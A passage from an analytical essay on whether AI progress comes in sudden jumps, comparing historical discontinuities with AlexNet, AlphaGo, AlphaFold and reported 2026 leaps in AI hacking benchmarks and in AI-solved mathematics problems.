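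In several of the ten events, a technology improved gradually until it crossed a threshold on some other measure, as the aeroplane did. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first one able to do so, in 1957, was bound to beat the fastest aeroplane by centuries of progress. Grace points out that someone who saw rockets gaining speed faster than aeroplanes could have predicted the jump.

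Two of the largest jumps came from discoveries in basic physics, and a chart of earlier progress would have been little help in predicting either. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, and physicists thought the accepted theory ruled this out above about 30 kelvin. A ceramic superconducted at about that temperature in 1986, and a related material did so above 90 kelvin a year later.

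Unusual spending or unusual aims also contributed. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the earlier record was about one mile. It was inaccurate and its shells were small, but its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun had been possible for some time but nobody had wanted one.

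This may be why jumps are most common in measures that few people are trying to maximise. Sixteen of AI Impacts' trends tracked a product feature that wasn't the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, including small and doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22.

Jumps also tend to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the jump and 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Grace made this count quickly and wanted someone to check it. If the count holds, forecasters who assume that progress returns to its old rate after every jump will often predict too little progress.

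### AlexNet, 2012

In the ImageNet contest, programs try to name the main object in a photograph and get five guesses. The best program got 28.2% of images wrong in 2010, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and about 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, three researchers from the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later called AlexNet, that got 16.4% wrong.

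AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three, four or six years ahead of the trend. The three-year figure is based on the raw error rate, which had fallen by 2.4 points the year before. AlexNet cut it by 9.4 points, nearly four years' progress at that rate. The higher figures are based on the logarithm or the reciprocal of the error rate, which account for the greater difficulty of going from 2% to 1% than from 50% to 49%.

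All three figures depend on a trend with only two data points. If the 2011 winner had done one percentage point better, AlexNet's lead on the raw measure would have been a year and a half instead of three years. The contest had not run long enough for anyone to say how far ahead of the trend AlexNet was.

AlexNet's components already existed. LeNet, an earlier network of the same general type, dated from 1998. In 2011, Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland trained such networks on graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once, and won a contest to recognise German traffic signs. The ImageNet database, released in 2009, supplied more than a million labelled photographs for training. With far fewer photographs, a network as large as AlexNet would have tended to memorise them instead of learning from them.

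People's expectations are harder to establish. According to a history of ImageNet by the database company Pinecone, most researchers dismissed ImageNet as too large and complex, at a time when few believed that more data would improve models. Pinecone wrote that account years later, and the traffic-sign result may have given some specialists higher hopes.

The best error rate fell by about 9% between 2010 and 2011. After AlexNet, it fell by roughly 40% a year, to 4.94% by early 2015. AlexNet therefore looks like the start of an acceleration, which began when somebody combined components that had been available for at least a year.

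### AlphaGo, 2016

In January 2016, Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion of the board game Go, by five games to none. The president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". Two months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

Just before the second match, Brundage (2016) argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that the jump was smaller than it looked. The best earlier programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, played like strong amateurs, while AlphaGo played like a lower-ranked professional, but AlphaGo had far more computing power. A version with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor rated around 2,200 on the Elo rating scale, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. The largest version, with 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, rated well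 over 3,000. Hardware alone accounted for this difference of 800 points, a lead large enough to win about 99 games in 100.

Brundage couldn't find an earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, though one from Facebook used 64 graphics processors. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, whereas Facebook had one or two. The amount that somebody was willing to spend on Go jumped in 2015, though the world's supply of computing power didn't. An input can therefore grow gradually overall but increase suddenly in one field when a rich company takes an interest.

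Better algorithms also contributed. AlphaGo used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and both guided its search through possible continuations. Brundage notes that even without search, AlphaGo beat all existing programs that used it. In 2017, a later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee, using a fraction of that version's hardware.

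Others were already trying neural networks. At the end of 2014, Chris Maddison and colleagues, two of whom later helped lead the AlphaGo project, published a network that chose the same move as an expert 55% of the time. In the months before DeepMind's announcement, Facebook used similar methods to improve its program by two or three dan, the grades that Go players use for strength. An experimental version of Zen with neural networks was also improving fast.

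The trend in Go programs is mixed evidence on whether AlphaGo's success was prepared in advance. In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the programs' progress and predicted that they would surpass humans in four years, which was one year too early. Progress then slowed, so a forecast made in 2014 would probably have given a later date. Brundage thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the reported trend, but said that a trend set by small teams with little hardware should never have been the only basis for a forecast.

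Experts disagreed about when a program would beat the best human Go players. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, thought it was about a decade away. Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved one form of poker, said in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. At about the same time, specialists at a meeting on AI for games generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Coulom's estimate may have been sensible for a field of hobbyists and small academic teams, but to make a better one he would have had to predict DeepMind's budget.

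### AlphaFold, 2018 and 2020

Proteins are chains of smaller units, called amino acids, that fold into complicated shapes. Working out a shape by experiment can take years, so biologists have long tried to predict it from the sequence of the chain. Since 1994, they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), using proteins whose shapes are not yet public. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, give the formula for its main score:

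score = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their true position, and P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If these are 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, the score is their average, 77.5. A random prediction scores about 20, one with the right overall shape scores about 50, and one as accurate as an experiment scores more than 90.

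Overall scores hardly improved between 2002 and 2016, but an important component, the prediction of which amino acids touch, did. When one amino acid mutates, another that touches it often mutates to compensate. Biologists can therefore look for contacts by comparing the same protein in many species and finding pairs that change together. For years this worked badly because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, and early methods couldn't distinguish such pairs from real contacts. From around 2010, new statistical methods addressed this by considering all the pairs at once. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, report that the best precision in predicting contacts had stayed at a little over 20%. It reached 47% in 2016 and, with deep neural networks, 70% in 2018.

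DeepMind first entered the CASP contest in 2018 and won with AlphaFold, which predicted distances between amino acids instead of only whether they touched. AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, compared its score with the average rate of improvement over the previous few contests. AlphaFold had made about 1.8 contests' worth of progress in one, or 3.6 years of progress in two, which put it about 1.6 years ahead of the trend. The second-place group had improved by almost exactly the expected amount. AlQuraishi, a biologist who also competed, warned that the rate came from only a few contests and that progress had been nearly flat for ten years before them.

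Components similar to those of this AlphaFold were already available. Weeks before the results, a group led by Jinbo Xu had published a method that also predicted distances, and some researchers expected it to win. AlQuraishi thought that without DeepMind, the field might have combined Xu's distances with another group's better folding software and made a similar advance by 2020. He also noted that the advance from 2014 to 2016 had been about as large as the one in 2018 but had produced few headlines.

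AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in 2020, was a much bigger surprise. Its median score was 92.4. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next best predictions were below 60. Lupas and colleagues, who helped judge the contest, recall another judge saying that the DeepMind team had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. As a check, Lupas and colleagues supplied a protein whose structure they had failed to work out for almost a decade, despite having experimental data. AlphaFold 2's prediction was good enough for them to finish working out the structure.

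How far ahead of trend was it? Lupas and colleagues give rough scores on hard proteins for 2016 and 2018, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues (2021), in a later overview with the same title as their first, give one for 2020:

| | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on hard proteins | 40 | 60 | 85 |
| Gain since the last contest | | 20 | 25 |
| Shortfall from a perfect 100 | 60 | 40 | 15 |
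| Cut in the shortfall | | 33% | 63% |

Measured in points, the advance in 2020 was only slightly bigger than the one in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 was about six months ahead of the fast pace set from 2016 to 2018. But the last points are usually the hardest to gain. Measured by the proportional cut in the shortfall, the 2020 contest showed nearly five years of progress at the same pace in only two years, which put AlphaFold 2 almost three years ahead. The jump would look far larger compared with the flat decade before 2016.

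After the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi wrote that if the trend continued, the average score on hard proteins might reach about 85 in 2022. AlphaFold 2 reached that level two years early. But in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he recalled that he had privately not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s. A DeepMind press release (2020) quotes Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, as saying the result came "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". He didn't name these people or their forecasts, so AlQuraishi's more specific estimates are better evidence.

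AlphaFold 2's components were public too. Chemistry World reports that DeepMind trained it on around 170,000 known structures, which biologists had spent decades collecting. The model's attention mechanism came from language processing. AlQuraishi had already published a system that, like AlphaFold 2, used a single network to learn to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. His system did poorly in 2018, partly because it used less information about related proteins. It shared one of AlphaFold 2's main ideas but had almost none of its performance, much like the precursors Yudkowsky described in his debate with Christiano.

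The first version of AlphaFold was therefore somewhat ahead of a rising trend. AlphaFold 2 is the closest to a real jump among the AI cases here. The other groups kept improving at about the pace AlQuraishi had expected, and by 2020 they had passed DeepMind's 2018 level, but they were still far below AlphaFold 2.

Scores for single proteins have since levelled off. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found a small improvement in 2022 and almost none in 2024, because predictions now match experiments about as closely as experimental error allows. The same methods produced a huge gain in 2022 on groups of proteins bound together, where there was more room to improve.

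### The problem of hindsight

AlexNet, AlphaGo and both versions of AlphaFold all pass the components test, but so does nearly every invention, because inventions are built from parts that already exist. A historian who works backwards from AlphaFold 2 will easily find its precursors, but has no reason to look for equally promising ideas that led nowhere. Protein research had many of these. Lupas and colleagues describe how new methods in the early 1990s gave biologists the impression of rapid and often decisive progress. The first CASP contest then showed that the methods worked badly on proteins whose shapes the researchers didn't already know. Someone could have taken those methods as a sign that a solution was near, when it was still more than 25 years away.

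It is also hard to predict when a breakthrough will happen from when its components appeared. LeNet came 14 years before AlexNet. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968, nearly half a century before AlphaGo.

A precursor is only useful as a warning if it is more common before breakthroughs than at other times. Suppose one field in ten will have a breakthrough within five years. If 90% of the fields that will have one contain promising components, but so do 80% of the others, then finding such components in a field raises its chance of a breakthrough from 10% to 11%. A doubling in measured ability from one contest to the next is much rarer. If it comes before half of all breakthroughs and appears in only 5% of other fields, seeing it raises the chance from 10% to 53%. These percentages are invented, but a real measure, the precision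 of contact predictions, almost doubled in 2016, two years before AlphaFold and four before AlphaFold 2.

Hindsight also affects which measure we choose for the trend test. Contact prediction looks like the obvious one to watch mainly because we know which approach won. In 2008, CASP's organisers added a category for refining rough predictions, because they expected methods based on patterns in data to hit a limit and atomic accuracy to require methods based on physics. Refinement made little progress in the contests of 2018 and 2020, and in 2020 no refined model came close to what AlphaFold 2 produced directly, so someone who followed that category would have seen no breakthrough coming.

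Some critics argue that finding a smooth trend behind a breakthrough is uninformative, because with enough archives and variables a researcher can find one behind anything, including the Industrial Revolution. They are right that progress can be gradual for the people who measure it and sudden for everyone else. European ships improved in small steps, for example, but their arrival was still sudden for the Aztecs. Smooth trends can still be useful, though, because people who had seen them in advance could have prepared.

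The best protection against hindsight is a forecast made before the event. Yamashita's extrapolation was one year early, Bowling's limit of five years held, and AlQuraishi's extrapolation was two years late. Coulom's judgement about Go and AlQuraishi's private expectation about proteins were both too late by most of a decade. The two extrapolations did better than the experts' intuitions about the same problems, but two is a very small sample, and people tend to remember the forecasts that came true. AlQuraishi himself wrote that there was no real reason to think his trend would continue without new ideas. AlphaFold 2 did bring new ideas, so someone who trusted the trend would have been roughly right about the date without knowing what would keep it going.

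## Were the 2026 leaps in hacking and mathematics sudden?

Two leaps drew most of the attention in 2026, one in hacking in April and one in mathematics between May and November. They are easier to judge than AlphaFold in one respect, because researchers were already tracking AI's hacking scores before April and OpenAI disclosed how many mathematical problems it had tried. But spending rose at the same time as ability, and the companies had private access to their models before anyone else saw what they could do.

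### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from public release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic (2026) reported "a striking leap in scores" over Claude Opus 4.6, its best model until then. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to selected organisations, including Mozilla, Cloudflare and Amazon's AWS, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar.

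A hacker needs to find a flaw in a program and then exploit it, which means using it to make the program do something it shouldn't. The success rates of the two steps multiply, like those of the tasks in the O-ring model. Suppose a model finds a usable flaw in 80% of the programs it examines but can exploit only 5% of the flaws it finds. It completes an attack on 4% of programs. If it learns to exploit half of the flaws it finds but gets no better at finding them, it completes an attack on 40%.

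Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses the two skills separately. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one scale, the Cyber-ECI, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. To correct for impossible questions, it treated 65% as a perfect score on one benchmark, whose creators estimated that only 60–70% of its flaws could be exploited in the required way.

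The best scores on the Cyber-ECI since early 2025 lie close to a straight line. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), so in April it reached a level the trend predicted for November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same spring, was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

At first, many people thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good at hacking, for two reasons. First, testers had used two versions of Mythos Preview. An early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through its development) was close to GPT-5.5, but the version that Glasswing's members received in April was much stronger. Second, both models scored near the maximum on many of the tests available at the time, so the gap became visible only when researchers published harder ones.

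The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both versions on two simulated company networks. In the first simulation, an attacker has to complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. These are the attempts that finished:

| Model | First network (32 steps) | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | none |
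| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The difference between 3 and 6 successes in ten attempts could easily be luck, but the results on the second network differ in the same direction. As in the chains of steps discussed earlier, counting only finished attempts makes the progress look more abrupt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and the early checkpoint 22, a gain of about a third, while successes went from none to three.

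The checkpoints also give a rare view of progress between releases. If the early checkpoint was about as good as GPT-5.5, Epoch AI's estimates imply that the model improved between the two versions by as much as models ordinarily do in roughly four months. Anthropic's researchers could have watched this improvement happen, but most outsiders saw only the final result.

### Finding flaws and paying to look for them

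The evidence on finding flaws looks even more dramatic. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had publicly recorded, and found about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. More were probably still to be recorded, since organisations often record a flaw some time after discovering it.

The spike coincided with a surge in spending. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. A 3.6-fold rise in the number of flaws found could come from spending 3.6 times as much on a model no better than the last, or from spending twice as much on a model that finds 1.8 times as many flaws per dollar. Nobody has published figures that separate the effect of spending from the effect of better models. The best models had saturated every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code.

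Earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw is presumably easier once someone else has located it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, had run several AI scanners on it before they got access to Mythos Preview. The new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had.

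That result is useful, but curl is a harsh test because it is one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world. There may have been little left for even a vastly better model to find. Organisations with less thoroughly checked code had a different experience. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the latest models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. It was describing OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, so this isn't evidence of a leap by Mythos Preview in particular.

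Mythos Preview's clearest advantage in finding flaws was that people wasted less time on false reports. Because the model is good at exploitation, it can often confirm that a suspected flaw is real before reporting it. Suppose an engineer needs two hours to check each report. Finding each real flaw takes 20 hours on average if one report in ten is real, but only four if one in two is. A team with limited time could then fix five times as many flaws, even if the model had found the same ones as its predecessor.

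So the leap in exploitation is reasonably well established, but the spike in recorded flaws can't be used to measure a second leap, because part of the spike came from organisations looking harder for flaws.

### The doubling times of hacking tasks

AISI also tracks a time horizon for hacking, much like METR's for software, but set at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then both well above even the faster trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

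The change in the estimated doubling time affects how surprising the new models look. A model whose horizon is four times as long as the trend predicts, or two doublings, would be 16 months early by the November estimate but only about nine months early by the February one. The February estimate of the doubling time was fairly robust, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

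AISI can't say how far above the trend Mythos Preview was, because AISI's tasks are too short. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. At one doubling every 4.7 months, that would have grown to about 40 minutes by April. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. Taken literally, this is far more than seven months of extra progress, even if Sonnet 4.5 was some way behind the best model of its day. But six tasks are very few, they may happen to suit AI, and AISI had timed human experts on only a few of them.

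The measured size of the leap also depends on how many tokens the tester lets a model process. AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models from different years, and without the limit the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. On the simulated networks it allowed 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that point. AISI found that recent models gain more from the extra tokens than older ones do.

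The break from the trend is much smaller on METR's general software tasks. AISI calculates that METR's 80% time horizon had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, and that including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only to 4.0 months. AISI says it is unclear whether the two new models are a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend, and two models are too few to tell.

### Was it a break in general capability?

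Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes benchmarks that aren't public. Its models' scores had closely followed a straight line until Mythos Preview. The article *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos Preview about 161 in April. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, scores would have risen about 2.6 points in two months. The 8-point gain put Mythos Preview roughly five and a half points above the trend, or about four months ahead of it.

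Anthropic also expressed the jump as a change in slope. If the faster progress began with Opus 4.5, the rate had risen by a factor of 1.86. If it began with Opus 4.6, the factor was 4.28. The estimates differ so much because a single step looks steeper when it is spread over less time. A one-off gain of five and a half points works out to about 15 points a year over the four and a half months since Opus 4.5, but 33 over the two months since Opus 4.6. If the gain happened only once, neither slope reliably predicts later progress.

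Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the earlier trend line. This suggests that whatever had raised Mythos Preview above the line hadn't raised Opus 4.7. Anthropic still had Mythos Preview, so it hadn't lost any capability.

Mythos Preview's size would explain this well. It is larger than the Opus models, and its tokens cost five times as much. *Claude Mythos #3*, a commentary on the model, argues that it should be above trend because it benefited from both the passage of time and its larger size. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that its training took about 10^27 operations, which is roughly what Epoch AI's long-run trend for training compute would predict for a leading model in 2026. If he is right, the industry's training compute grew at its usual rate, while one company increased its own in a single large step.

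Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. It did not publish the details, though it gave outside reviewers more information. This explanation may well be the same as the previous one. Anthropic could have discovered how to train a larger model successfully, in which case the discovery would matter mainly because it made more compute usable. A general improvement in training methods should have helped Opus 4.7 as well, unless it came too late for that model.

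Chance is a weaker explanation for the score, because Anthropic's earlier models had been close to the line. But chance probably affected the date, because a company that trains a new size of model once every year or two will show a jump whenever it happens to finish. Anthropic may also have worked hardest on the abilities its private benchmarks measure, which would make the jump look larger on its index than on the public one.

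It is less clear whether the whole field departed from its earlier trend. The technologist Ramez Naam converted Mythos Preview's score to the public index and found that Anthropic had gone from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead, but that progress at the frontier had not accelerated. Greenblatt doubted that the analysis was meaningful, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes an apparent error in one of the older scores.

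Later results make the leap in hacking look more like a one-time jump than a lasting increase in the pace of progress. In June, Anthropic released Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, which Epoch AI calls modestly better. On one test of complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 29% for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8, which is newer than Mythos Preview but belongs to the smaller Opus line, succeeded only 17% of the time, which is more evidence that model size mattered.

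People often argue that even this was mostly continuous progress. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom *Claude Mythos #3* quotes, pointed out that scores on the hacking test Cybench had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. People who followed those scores had no reason to be astonished that AI could hack. The scores are good evidence that the ability didn't come from nowhere, but they don't explain why this model was several months ahead of the trend.

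### From olympiad medals to the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, publicly known AI results went from school competitions to the most famous open problem in the subject in sixteen months. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. Unlike an open problem, which may have no solution within reach, a competition problem has a known solution that a talented student can find in hours.

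Research problems of intermediate difficulty came next. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple had been open for years before the mathematicians who set them found solutions. For a second round in June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten problems got a passing grade across four AI systems.

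By then, AI had solved an important open problem. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that it was a general-purpose reasoning model, which OpenAI had tried on a collection of Erdős's problems. Within a week, human mathematicians had adapted the model's technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

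People were also solving Erdős's problems before that. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of them, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, or between five and six a month. Some of these had been solved years earlier but were still listed as open. So part of any rise in solved problems can come from listing problems and checking whether they have already been solved, much as part of the spike in software flaws came from searching harder for them.

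In August, OpenAI published ten results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. In September, it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof, produced by an internal model, that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Results on 372 problems followed on 6 October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

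### Why 372 results came out on one day

In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) called 6 October one of the biggest days in mathematical history. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to a hard problem. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

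OpenAI chose to publish the results together. The dates in the titles of several of the main papers run from 23 September to 7 October. Publishing the 372 results evenly over those two weeks would have meant about 27 a day. The model existed even earlier, as it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by 5 September. Publishing from the start of September would have meant about ten results a day for five weeks. Publishing the results together therefore explains why so many appeared on one day, but September would still have been an extraordinary month if they had been spread over it.

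Large amounts of compute per problem explain some of the other successes. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, at a cost of millions of dollars, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), which quotes *Scientific American*. The agents took 88 hours. By contrast, almost every October result came from one agent and one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute at the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) very roughly estimates that this would cost $100 to $1,000.

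According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find the solutions for the ten August results would have cost about $2,000. If that is the total, each result cost about $200, which is within the range for October. Willison (2026), in a post of the same name, read the figure as $2,000 per result, which would be more than the October results cost. On either reading, OpenAI didn't get from ten results to 372 by spending more on each successful attempt.

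Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The model got a publishable result on 372 of them, or about 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of those results as full solutions, which is about 234, or 6% of all the problems. Most of the others solved only special cases. OpenAI therefore paid for about 17 attempts per full solution. If every attempt cost as much as a successful one, each full solution would have cost between $1,700 and $17,000.

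We don't have the equivalent rate for August. As Willison noted at the time, OpenAI gave no count of the problems on which its model had failed. In a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI, one writer guessed that it had solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures it was given. With that guess, we can divide the 37-fold increase from 10 results to 372 into two parts:

| Assumed success rate in August | Problems posed in August | Increase from posing more problems | Increase from a higher success rate |
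|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 4× | 9.3× |
| 3% | 333 | 12× | 3.1× |
| 5% | 200 | 20× | 1.9× |

Unless the August rate was close to 1%, most of the increase came from posing more problems. This calculation is crude because OpenAI described the August results as a selection, so it may have had other results, and the problems in the two sets weren't equally hard. The rate depends on which problems one chooses, since Leech and colleagues mention a 45% success rate from an earlier announcement.

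Automatic checking made it practical to pose thousands of problems with a success rate below 10%. If an expert had needed one working day to judge each attempt, 4,000 attempts would have taken about 16 years. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, can verify the proof of a correctly stated theorem without an expert reading it. When Leech and colleagues wrote, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. Aaronson remarked that hardly any human had yet understood the proofs.

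### How steady progress could have produced October

The remaining question about October is whether the model's success rate had itself jumped. OpenAI thought so, and referred to a "step change in performance" of the internal model (quoted in Willison's 2026 post on the Navier–Stokes proof). OpenAI didn't say how large the change was or what had caused it.

A rough calculation shows how much a steady trend could explain. Suppose AI's general capability had risen by 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with no jumps, and that OpenAI's 4,000 problems formed a test as steep as ARC-AGI. We can then work backwards from 9.3% in October 2026 to the score that a model would have got on the same problems at earlier dates:

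| | Oct 2024 | Apr 2025 | Oct 2025 | Apr 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Results from 4,000 problems | 1 | 4 | 17 | 83 | 372 |

On these assumptions, a model could have produced 83 results in April 2026, before the unit-distance result, if somebody had posed all 4,000 problems and checked the answers. A researcher who tried ten problems in October 2025 would almost certainly have failed on all of them and might have concluded that AI was useless for research. A year later, the same researcher would have had a better than even chance of getting at least one result.

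The table also gives about 6% for August, slightly above the guess of 1–5%. If the guess is right, there could have been a step between August and October, but the numbers are too uncertain to show that there was.

This argument depends on how steep the test is. With WeirdML's gentler slope, the same trend would imply about 120 results in October 2025, and someone would probably have noticed that much ability. Open problems are probably a steep test, because every step of a proof has to be right and a nearly complete proof usually doesn't count as a solution. But a real jump in ability during 2026 would also fit what we know. Running an older model on the same 4,000 problems with the same budget would test this, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include that comparison.

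According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), the results up to July were an "existence proof" that AI could contribute to research mathematics, but they left several questions open. Epoch AI keeps a list of open problems, graded by importance, that researchers can use to measure a success rate. In the comment mentioned above, the *Understanding AI* writer reported that AI had solved 3 of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones. Such a list would have been much more useful in 2024, when AI would have solved none of them.

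The shared timing is some evidence against a secret discovery at one company. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on Navier–Stokes for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex extensively. Buckmaster says they had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI started its own attempt on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Buckmaster suspected that information about their work had helped OpenAI. Whether or not it had, people using commercially available models had come close to the same result at about the same time. OpenAI's internal model may have been a big step forward, but it wasn't the only route to such results.

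### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) tests whether the results mattered by ranking open problems according to how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four.

That is a large departure from the trend by AI Impacts' definition. The 32 problems solved in six months would have taken more than 34 years at the earlier average rate, so the discontinuity is at least 33 years. Even at the record rate of four a year, they would have taken eight years. AlexNet, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 were each at most a few years ahead of the trend, so this is the only AI case here that passes the ten-year threshold.

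But it is a discontinuity in mathematics, on a measure as strict as exact match. The calculation above shows how steady gains in ability could produce a burst of solutions. The burst can't continue at the same rate for long, because at 32 solutions every six months the list would run out in little more than a year.

The results don't support the narrower explanation that AI is especially good at one easy kind of problem, such as finding a counterexample to a general claim. Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, and djbinder found that among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a smaller share of AI's solutions than of people's.

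Mathematics did jump in the sense that decades of results arrived within months. How much the models' ability jumped is unknown, but it could be much less than the number of results suggests. In hacking, the evidence supports a modest jump of about seven months in the ability to exploit flaws, but it is unclear whether the ability to find them jumped at all.

The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case to explain by scoring, because partial progress towards it can be measured. The hypothesis is that certain solutions of an equation, the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, all have a real part of 1/2. For 167 years, mathematicians could rule out only real parts of 1 or more and a narrowing sliver just below 1. One of OpenAI's October papers proved that no real part is above 7/8, a quarter of the way from 1 to 1/2. Alpöge's proof covered the remaining three quarters 45 days later.

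A slightly worse version came first, as Christiano would expect, and the October paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. But the number theorist Frank Calegari called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". A chart of the best known bound would have been almost flat until October, and the better version followed six and a half weeks later.

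## Is overall progress smooth, and are its inputs still growing gradually?

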